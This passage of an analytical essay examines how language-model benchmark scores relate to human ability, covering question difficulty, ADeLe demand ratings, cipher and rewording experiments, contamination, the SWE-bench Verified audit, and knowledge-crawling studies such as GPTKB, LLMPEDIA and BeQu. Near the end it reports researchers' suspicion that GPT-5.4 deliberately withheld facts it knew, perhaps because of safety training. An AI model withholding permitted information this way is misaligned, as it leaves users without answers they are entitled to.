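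|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English and SAT reading and writing | about 0.3 on each | 22–26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Questions that were hard for medical students were mostly easy for the models. The reverse was rare. Among the third of questions that were easiest for students, at most 1.3% on any of the four exams were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. A question may be hard for students because it concerns a rare disease, and rarity probably matters less for a model whose training text includes whole medical libraries.

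Not all of the low correlations are evidence against invariance. Over 90% of the models answered three-quarters of the medical questions correctly, so the questions varied little in difficulty for the models, which alone would lower the correlation. Contamination may also have made some hard questions easy. It would help to know how closely question difficulties match between two separate groups of students, since even those wouldn't match perfectly.

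Even with these allowances, the medical exam's questions don't seem to fall in the same order of difficulty for models as for people. This affects the measured lead more than the number of right answers, because under the selection formula the lead depends on the exam's mix of easy and hard questions.

### Ranking models without a human trait

An exam that misleads when used to compare models with people can still rank models correctly, which may be all a company choosing between two models needs. Suppose two models have both memorized every law in the physics exam, but one can solve 40% of new problems and the other 60%. They score 14 and 16, so the exam puts them in the right order. The person who could solve 70% also scores 14, below the better model, despite being the best physicist of the three.

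Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025). As Sühr and colleagues summarize his case, shared tests with fixed training and test data let researchers try any method that improved the score. The resulting rankings often hold on other datasets and tasks. The best-known evidence comes from Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 2019. The models' accuracy changed a lot, but their order stayed the same. If that is typical, readers can trust a benchmark's ranking of models while putting little weight on the exact percentages.

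Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models but doubt how widely this holds. They cite later work in which rankings were stable only among models trained on the same data. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law could raise a model's score above that of a model that is better at chemistry. They conclude that a comparison between models and people can't be generalized from one task to another, because people haven't learned from the same data as any model.

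For language models alone, the evidence supports Hardt more than this suggests. Desai and colleagues tested models from 31 families, which certainly didn't all share the same training data, and the models' rankings on different capability benchmarks still correlated consistently. Training aimed at one subject can change a ranking, but it evidently hasn't made rankings arbitrary.

The common factor also supports this defence. If most benchmarks partly measure the same thing, combining them should cancel some of their individual faults. An index such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, is easiest to justify if such a factor exists. The factor can be useful for prediction whether it reflects intelligence or mainly model size and training data. Similarly, shoe size would be a useful predictor of reading ability in a primary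 school, even though it doesn't measure literacy, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

The same example shows the limit of such a predictor, since shoe size does not predict reading ability among adults. A predictor calibrated on models may fail on people, and on new models built differently. A single index also hides uneven abilities, which matter to anyone who needs a model for a particular job.

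### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to keep the abilities separate and still predict success. Their method, ADeLe, rates what each question demands before anyone looks at which models can answer it.

The team wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions at every level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it. A question like this may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. The last two scales rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions marked all-or-nothing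 are harder to get right than one, but they need no more mathematical ability. A separate measure rates how hard it is to guess the answer.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, which shows that people and GPT-4o read the scales alike. GPT-4o was among the models that judged students' difficulties poorly in Li and colleagues' study, but that doesn't necessarily cast doubt on its ratings here, because ADeLe uses it for the narrower task of matching a question to a written description of a demand. The predictions test whether the ratings also correspond to anything that makes models fail, which agreement with people doesn't show.

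To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability. They plot a model's success rate against the level of that demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and its average accuracy on the same questions was 62%. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would not change, so the measured ability would stay the same. This method therefore removes one effect of question selection, the drop in a model's result when a test includes more hard questions.

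The demand profiles also show that a set of civil-service exam questions presented as a test of logical reasoning requires a good deal of several other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* study, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The shared label is misleading in that case, since both scores can be right.

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models. It used only a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessability to estimate the chance that the language model would answer correctly. The average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate language models, was 0.84 on held-out questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A fine-tuned Llama model given the full text of each question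 did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but slightly worse on new ones (0.79), and its results dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The demand-based estimates were also well calibrated. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about four percentage points on average.

Microsoft gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. But in the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of predictions that are correct. The average of 0.75 on new benchmarks is a better guide to how the method would do on something truly unfamiliar. That is clearly better than guessing, but the method would still make many errors.

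The team's scales, though written by people, predict models' failures well enough to show that human concepts of ability describe something real in models' behaviour. It wasn't obvious that they would. The team drew its list of abilities from research on people, animals and AI, and the scale for the amount of work uses the time a competent person would need. If these descriptions captured only what people find hard, they would predict models' failures poorly.

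The success still depends partly on what people thought to include. All 20 benchmarks came from the existing stock, which had few questions on spatial reasoning or other people's minds, so the scales for those abilities are the least tested. The set of scales would also miss any source of difficulty that nobody wrote a scale for. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, found that models do better when the right answer is a common string of text. The scale for unusual questions may capture some of this effect, but an ordinary question can have an unusual answer. Such gaps may partly explain why predictions on new benchmarks worsened more for models trained to reason at length, though Zhou and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to a lack of varied and very difficult questions.

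ADeLe could in principle measure a model's lead over people more fairly than an exam total does, because it would compare them one ability at a time. This would require the same level of a demand to mean the same thing for both. The study tested 15 language models and no people, so researchers would still need to give the questions to a large group of people, fit the same curves, and check whether people and models with equal measured abilities succeed on the same items.

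## Experiments that alter the questions

Researchers can also learn what a score means by changing the questions and seeing whether the score changes. Usually the altered question requires the same ability but differs in something that shouldn't matter to anyone who has that ability, such as the wording, the numbers or the answer format. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the original score depended partly on the altered feature.

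To measure how new wording affects a model's lead over people, researchers have to give both the original and the altered questions to people as well. The lead changes only if one side loses more points than the other. If both lose about the same, the new wording has probably just made the questions harder. Most of these experiments test only models, so they measure a model's absolute score but not its lead.

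### Answers that are unlikely as text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue in *Embers of autoregression* (2024) that tests designed for people tend to reveal only what models share with people. Many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so models and people who answer correctly give the same answer. When a model is wrong, a human test may catch only the mistakes that people tend to make, because its designers had those in mind. The team therefore started from what developers mostly train models to do, which is to predict the next word of internet text, and asked which tasks that training should make difficult.

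One of their 11 tasks was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it in online forums to hide spoilers. Anyone who knows the rule can decode a message, whether or not the original text makes sense.

The team took ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used a language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones, then shuffled all but the first and last words, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

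Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. A model looking for the most probable output given some input is in effect looking for the output that maximizes

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The second factor is how likely the output is as a piece of text. It shouldn't matter for a cipher, because only one sentence could have produced the coded message, and the first factor is zero for all the others. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never perfect. Suppose it estimates 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as likely to appear in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then wins by 10 to 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

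GPT-4 made this kind of error. When a coded message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". On sentences with one such unexpected word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. SimpleBench's trick questions may exploit a similar tendency to favor the familiar.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness on other tasks.

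| Task | Easier version for GPT-4 | Harder version for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | ordinary sentence: 51% | shuffled sentence: 13% |
| Reverse the order of some words | answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | answer is improbable text: 53% |
| Move misplaced articles (*a*, *the*) | answer is an ordinary sentence: 83% | answer is improbable text: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common variant: 42% | a rare variant: 23% |

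The last row concerns how common the task is, not how likely the answer is. Ciphers show this effect even more strongly. Of the 25 possible shifts, those of 1, 3 and 13 places are the most common in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. An examiner can safely assume that a person who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, but cannot assume this of GPT-4, so measurement invariance clearly fails.

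One objection is that tasks involving letters are unfair to models, which receive text as tokens. McCoy and colleagues tested the models' spelling and found that the models could reliably spell their tokens. The models also have to decode both the ordinary and the shuffled sentences letter by letter, so tokens can't easily account for the whole gap between the two.

The team used the simplest possible prompts to compare two versions of a task under the same conditions, and it doesn't claim that models are incapable of these tasks. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers substantially, so the 13% is a poor estimate of the most it could do. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 still did better on common shifts and likely sentences.

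People also find likely sentences easier to process, and they sometimes do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would show smaller effects because they can apply an explicit rule. This seems very likely for ciphers, but the experiment didn't test any people.

Ibrahim and Cheng build on this work in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), arguing that tests should account for difficulties specific to models, such as sensitivity to wording and to how often a task appears in the training data. They want researchers to use such tests alongside the human ones, which they still consider useful.

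### Do reasoning models still do this?

GPT-4 usually answered the cipher questions immediately. Later models are trained specifically to write out intermediate steps, which should help them apply a rule. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first such model. It did substantially better than its predecessors on many of the tests but still showed the same patterns.

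*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes examples that suggest a reasoning model can still be biased toward likely text. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but only after a long chain of reasoning that repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message with a shift of 3, the model worked through the steps correctly but then gave the wrong final answer. These are single examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

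*CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of encrypted messages, provides weaker evidence. The models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made many errors decrypting names in messages encrypted with either of two particular ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the rest of a message, so models that rely partly on guessing likely text would be expected to make these errors. But names could also be difficult for other reasons.

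All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, many of which can also run code. A short program can decode any shift cipher, however strange the message. Current models therefore may not have GPT-4's 38-point gap on this task, or any gap at all. The results for o1 show only that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Any remaining effect would probably be easier to find on tasks that are hard for current models and can't be solved by a short program.

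### Rewording MMLU

A model that has seen an exam question before may recognize the wording without understanding the subject. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a March 2026 preprint, Reddy M and Karmakar tested for this in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. They call these frontier models, though stronger ones were available by then.

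Researchers first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer both appeared in the search results. This was true of 13.8% of the questions. The search could miss reworded copies, and it couldn't show whether any model had trained on the pages it found. The highest rate was 66.7% in philosophy, but that represents only six of nine questions.

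The paper also estimates that contamination added about four points to the models' accuracy. It calculates this by multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by comparing flagged and unflagged questions, so the estimate depends heavily on the 0.4 factor.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version tested the same knowledge in different words, and the other, indirect version described the main things in the question instead of naming them. For example, an indirect version of "Which genus does edelweiss belong to?" might replace "edelweiss" with "the white, woolly Alpine flower sold as a souvenir".

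| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The indirect versions lowered average accuracy by 7.0 points overall, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording. But an indirect question also adds a step, such as working out that the souvenir is edelweiss, and people would probably lose points for the same reason. The 5.1-point drop on the plainly reworded questions is a better measure of reliance on wording, if the rewriting didn't introduce mistakes. The paper doesn't describe people checking that each new version still had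 the same answer.

Such mistakes could matter a lot in a sample this small. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of 19.8 points is equivalent to each model losing three or four questions, so a few bad rewrites of law questions could account for most of the drop. GPT-4o also did better on its own rewordings than on the originals, which may be chance but is another reason to use a different rewriter.

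The figures have other problems. The original accuracy is 66.0% when averaged by subject but 61.5% when averaged by model, and using the subject average would make the indirect drop 11.5 points. The subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions, so the two averages should almost match. DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is hardly better than guessing on a benchmark where GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The team may have had trouble extracting the model's answers from its replies.

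Reddy M and Karmakar's results don't support their argument that the drops were also largest in the most contaminated subjects. Their "ethics" questions came from an MMLU subject called moral scenarios, but the high contamination rates they cite are for philosophy and moral disputes. For law, they cite the rate for professional accounting. None of the six subjects they reworded is in their list of the 15 most contaminated.

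In the third experiment, the models had to fill in a hidden part of a question. In one version, the model saw the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and had to write the missing option. In the other, it had to supply a missing word from the question. A question counted as memorized if the model's option shared at least half of its words or word pieces with the original, or if the model supplied the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

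That figure is much too high as an estimate of the share of questions the models had memorized. The paper compares the missing-word results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, but language models are trained to predict words from context. Anyone could fill the gap in "Which genus does edelweiss ____ to?" without having seen the question. A missing wrong option can also be easy to guess, as when the others are 10, 20 and 40. A better baseline would be the models' success on similar questions written after their training ended. The models reproduced 14.2% of the missing options exactly, which suggests memorization more strongly, but some of those could also be good guesses.

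DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a missing word or option exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. The paper attributes this to a distinctive form of memorization. A simpler possibility is that the model wrote long replies, which would rarely match exactly but could easily contain half the words of an option.

The three experiments make it plausible that familiarity raises MMLU scores, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much. They are even less informative about the models' lead over people, because they didn't test people, who often study past papers before an exam.

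### A benchmark retired after an audit

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its 500 problems come from real software projects, and automated tests check whether a model's fix works. One of OpenAI's two reasons was contamination. According to The Decoder, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

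OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, because a model can pass without much skill by remembering the accepted fix, or fail after working out a different but correct one. Neither problem would be obvious from the score, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

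### Languages that no one has written

Researchers can use constructed languages to test models on tasks whose answers are very unlikely to be in their training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, the first part of a two-part preprint, to test the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving examples, and designed the rules so that correct answers would look nothing like normal text. Each model gave 50 answers for each set of rules, across slightly different wordings of the prompt.

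One group of prompts contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was about 57%. The list was the same in both cases, so GPT-4o wasn't simply repeating unusual material from the prompt.

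Another group asked models for a second, irrelevant verb after each main verb. In one version, the instructions added that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first. All the models then chose verbs less similar in meaning, although neighbouring verbs in normal text tend to be related. This is good evidence against the claim that the models follow only surface patterns. It doesn't show, and the team doesn't claim, that they understand instructions as people do.

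The models had much more trouble with translation. The hardest task, dan-1, had about 17 rules, and the correct answer used none of the characters in the prompt. The digit zero, for example, replaced the space between words. The team scored each answer by how closely its mix of short character sequences matched the key's, with 1 meaning the same mix. Qwen3-32B had a median of 0.65 when it reasoned before answering, and it sometimes matched the key exactly. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of 0.

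These results would have been hard to predict from the models' benchmark scores. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct scores 77.3% on MMLU and 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that at least some benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are meant to. They also cite the earlier *GSM-Symbolic*, in which controlled changes to school mathematics problems lowered models' scores.

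Their conclusion is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure the ability to follow any kind of instruction. But dan-1 is an extreme case, and a model could follow ordinary instructions well and still fail it. The Llama model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its failure is weak evidence about benchmarks. Many people might also fail to apply 17 unfamiliar rules correctly at the first attempt. Until people try these tasks, the results can't show whether benchmarks exaggerate models' lead over people.

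### When the test hides an ability

Altering a question can also reveal that the original made a model look less able than it is. The psychologist Chaz Firestone explained why in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or machine can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist with a broken wrist will play badly but hasn't forgotten the music. Firestone argued that comparing people and machines is fair only if the comparison allows for the different limits on each side's performance.

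Developmental psychologists have long had to alter their questions. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when they hear its name, although they can't yet say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they know. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) called such extra requirements auxiliary task demands and looked for the same problem in 13 openly available models.

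One of Hu and Frank's experiments used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, the model had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was more grammatical. They asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences. In the less demanding version, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which doesn't require it to understand a question about grammar or connect its judgement with a number.

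The models generally did better when the researchers read off the probabilities than when they asked directly. Some of the smaller models, from the Pythia and OLMo families, did hardly better than chance on the direct question. If the other models had also got it wrong, someone who used only that question might wrongly conclude that they had no sense of grammar.

Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds:

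$$\text{demand gap} = \ln\frac{a_L}{1-a_L} - \ln\frac{a_H}{1-a_H}$$

Here $a_L$ is accuracy on the less demanding version and $a_H$ is accuracy on the more demanding one. To take invented scores, a small model that scored 80% and 50% would have a gap of 1.39, and a large one that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75. The gap generally shrank as models got larger. The same was true when the researchers compared choosing the answer to a reasoning problem with producing the answer. The Pythia models were an exception, and their gap stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested a single model over the course of its training on two other tasks, reasoning by analogy and predicting the last word of a passage, and the gap shrank as training went on.

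However, a less demanding format isn't always easier. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest this may be because the study's wrong options were deliberately tempting. What counts as an extra demand also depends on the test's purpose. Understanding the question is an extra demand in a test of grammar, but a legal assistant has to do it as part of the job.

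These findings probably matter less for a large model answering short questions, since the gap was smallest in the most capable models. The largest model Hu and Frank tested had 70 billion parameters. They couldn't test models available only through a company's interface, because they needed exact probabilities. In longer tasks, a leading model may still face extra demands, such as using unfamiliar tools or keeping to a required format.

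In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of underestimating a model. One is to treat a failure as proof that an ability is missing when an extra demand of the task may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model reached the answer differently from a person. On their view, a model that uses a different method can still have a real ability.

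The cipher results help show where this second point applies. It would be unfair to dismiss GPT-4's success at rot-13 merely because it didn't count through the alphabet as a person would. But its method failed when the shift changed from 13 to 12, and that narrowness is a good reason to deny that GPT-4 had a general ability to decode shift ciphers, whether or not people use the same method.

Extra demands can even change whether people or models appear to be ahead. Andrew Lampinen reexamined a comparison of people and models on sentences with nested clauses. People had seemed better, but they had received instructions and training that the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

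### How much should an irrelevant feature count?

An experiment that alters questions can show that a score depends on a feature that shouldn't matter, but it can't measure how able the model is across a wider range of tasks, because that depends on how often the feature occurs in those tasks. McCoy and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy at decoding both ordinary and shuffled sentences. If 5% of the messages someone wanted to decode were like the shuffled sentences and the rest were ordinary, GPT-4 would get about 49% right. If half were shuffled, it would get 32%. Because the shuffled sentences were created to be unlike anything people normally write, the experiment doesn't show how common such messages are, or how often other tasks call for equally improbable answers.

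## What models know when no one picks the questions

Researchers can alter only questions that somebody has already thought of. To find the rest of the knowledge in a model, they can ask it for everything about a named subject and then check the answer. GPTKB, LLMPEDIA and BeQu are surveys of this kind. They aren't fully independent evidence, because they share some methods and Simon Razniewski of TU Dresden is an author of all three.

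### Crawling a model's memory

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started from one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for triples about him, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett". They then had the model identify which objects were named entities, and asked it for triples about each new one. The crawl reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The team stopped it after ten steps and merged duplicates, such as relations called "isA" and "instanceOf".

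This recursive elicitation produced GPTKB, a collection of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. It took 27 hours and cost $3,500. The next year, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with the larger GPT-4.1 for about $14,000 and collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

These totals depend heavily on the procedure. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that the first run was only in English and had an artificial depth limit. The prompt also told the model that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one 5 or 10, and the answers clustered around 10 and 50 triples. When the team asked about Bush 100 times, about half the runs gave around 21 triples and about a third gave around 38. Hu and colleagues therefore say methods like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

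About 63% of GPTKB's entities had no entry in Wikidata, a volunteer-built database with 113 million entries. GPTKB also had thousands of triples about people's hobbies, which Wikidata has no field for. At the tenth step, web searches still confirmed that about 70% of the entities existed. Others were invented, such as a series of officers called K.I.T.T. XV, K.I.T.T. XVI and so on.

The statements were less reliable than the names. A check against web search results found 31% of a sample of GPT-4o-mini's triples to be true, 61% plausible and 7% false. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, despite the apparent large improvement, because the second check rated far fewer statements plausible.

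A crawl like this still involves selection, since $s(x)$ in the selection formula becomes the chance that the model itself brings up fact $x$. The model is instructed to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject, so it should tend to bring up what it knows. Its statements are therefore likely to be more accurate than its answers would be on all the facts about the same subjects. The model also learned what to bring up from text that people wrote. GPTKB gives someone's nationality as American about 119,000 times, as Indian 7,000 times and as Chinese 3,000 times. The crawl covers far more facts than an exam does, but the model's choice of facts still introduces an availability bias.

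### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used the same kind of crawl to produce whole articles, which are closer to what people read. A model wrote an encyclopedia article without looking anything up and marked the names that deserved their own articles. After some filtering, those names became the next subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles. Llama-3.3-70B and a version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller runs brought the total to about 1.3 million.

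Checking every article would have cost too much, so the public audit covered 20,092 claims from articles on 2,010 subjects, according to *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website. A judge model split each article into at most ten claims. The researchers then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that nothing in the article could influence the search. The judge model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.

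| GPT-5-mini articles | Number | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the seed | 10 | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Two links | 184 | Wikipedia | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| Four links | 134 | Wikipedia | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Six links | 102 | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 567 | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample | 779 | other websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
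| Random sample, subject not in Wikipedia | 311 | other websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The 94.0% figure at one link from the seed comes from only ten articles, though the steady fall after that is hard to dismiss. The headline figure of 68.4% covers only the 567 of 1,000 randomly sampled subjects that had Wikipedia articles.

The last two rows show how much the support rate depends on the source used to check the claims. The 311 articles in the last row seem to be part of the 779 above them. If so, the other 468 are about subjects that Wikipedia covers, and their claims have an average support rate of about 56%, about the same as for subjects missing from Wikipedia. When the judge checked claims about Wikipedia's subjects against Wikipedia itself, the rate was 68.4%, so the choice of source made a difference of about 12 points.

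Fame made a larger difference. For 1,000 of the most-edited subjects in Wikipedia, the judge found support for 86.0% of LLMPEDIA's claims in Wikipedia and 76.3% on other websites, which is 18 to 20 points higher than for the random sample. The model probably knows more about famous subjects, but they also have longer Wikipedia articles and more web pages about them, so the judge is more likely to find support for a true claim. The same two explanations apply to the fall in support from one link to six.

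The three models also wrote about different subjects. They all started from Vannevar Bush, but when each had written about 120,000 articles, only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in what the models know, but a model that hadn't reached a subject by its 120,000th article may still know plenty about it.

### Does this contradict the MMLU scores?

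Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with the scores of over 90% that leading models get on MMLU, and conclude that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in longer texts. But the two percentages measure different things. An MMLU score is the share of a fixed list of questions, all with known answers, that the model gets right. The LLMPEDIA figure is the share of the model's own claims that Wikipedia confirms, so a claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover lowers it.

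Between 68.4% and 98.9% of GPT-5-mini's claims are true, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true. The share would reach 90% if about 71% of the unverifiable claims were true. If they are excluded, which is closer to what an exam does, an average of 97.1% of the claims in an article are correct. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-5-mini is more or less accurate in its articles than leading models are on MMLU.

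Some unverifiable claims are true. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims in an article about a research society's annual meeting, and neither supported nor contradicted the other six. Other websites supported five of those six. This is only one article, and it was chosen to demonstrate the website.

Others are probably false, and the low rate of refuted claims does little to rule this out. If a model invents the year a minor painter won a local prize, there is probably no page that contradicts it, so the claim counts as unverifiable. BeQu also tested how readily models invent things by asking about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91.

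Saeed and Razniewski's main paper treats the growing share of unverifiable claims as knowledge that the evaluation can't reach. Their companion paper more carefully concludes that the evidence can't distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention, and the audit supports no more than that. Their more basic criticism of MMLU still holds, because we can learn very little about such claims from a high MMLU score, whether or not they are true.

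### Asking for everything a model knows

LLMPEDIA checks what a model writes but not what it leaves out. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) introduced BeQu in *Beyond Questions* to measure both. They drew entities at random from Wikipedia's article titles and gave models the GPTKB prompt, which asks for every fact the model knows about a subject. One entity in a preliminary run was the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building in the United States. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied its architect, address and year of construction. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong town.

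For each entity, the team collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, and had a language model extract a list of reference facts from them. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the collected pages support, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the model states. BeQu contains 10,000 entities, and the main experiment tested 20 models on 500 of them, with five runs each.

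The benchmark combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) into one score, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.671 and a recall of 0.264, so its F1 is $2 \times 0.671 \times 0.264 / 0.935$, or about 0.379. The published figure is 0.378, the average of the F1 scores from the five runs. A simple average of precision and recall would be 0.47, but F1 stays closer to the lower number, so a model can't score well by listing only two or three facts it is sure of.

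| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.7% | 5.6% | 0.086 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, though its lead over the two Gemini models is too small to be reliable. No model's recall was above 35%. As with LLMPEDIA's claims, the sources neither confirmed nor contradicted most of GPT-5.4's unsupported statements. The judge put 28.2% of the model's statements in this group and found only 4.7% contradicted.

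Recall depends partly on how many facts a model lists, so GPT-5.4's recall of 26% may understate how many of the reference facts it could give. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% and its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people and recalled only 13.5% of the facts about all 100. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was deliberately withholding facts, perhaps because of its safety training.

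Results from successive OpenAI models support the same conclusion. In an earlier experiment on 200 entities, F1 fell from 0.453 for GPT-5.1 to 0.284 for GPT-5.2 and later rose to 0.507 for GPT-5.5. Most of the change came from recall, while precision stayed high. It is more likely that the models changed in how readily they volunteer facts than that OpenAI removed so much knowledge from one release and restored it soon afterwards.

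The measurements also have limits, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. BeQu includes only entities with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, at least ten statements on Wikidata and acceptable ratings from a language model for informativeness and clarity. Recall would probably be lower for Wikipedia subjects chosen without these filters. The reference facts are also incomplete. In a check on 100 entities, 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information in 200 pages, and the missing facts may well be rarer ones that models are less likely to list.

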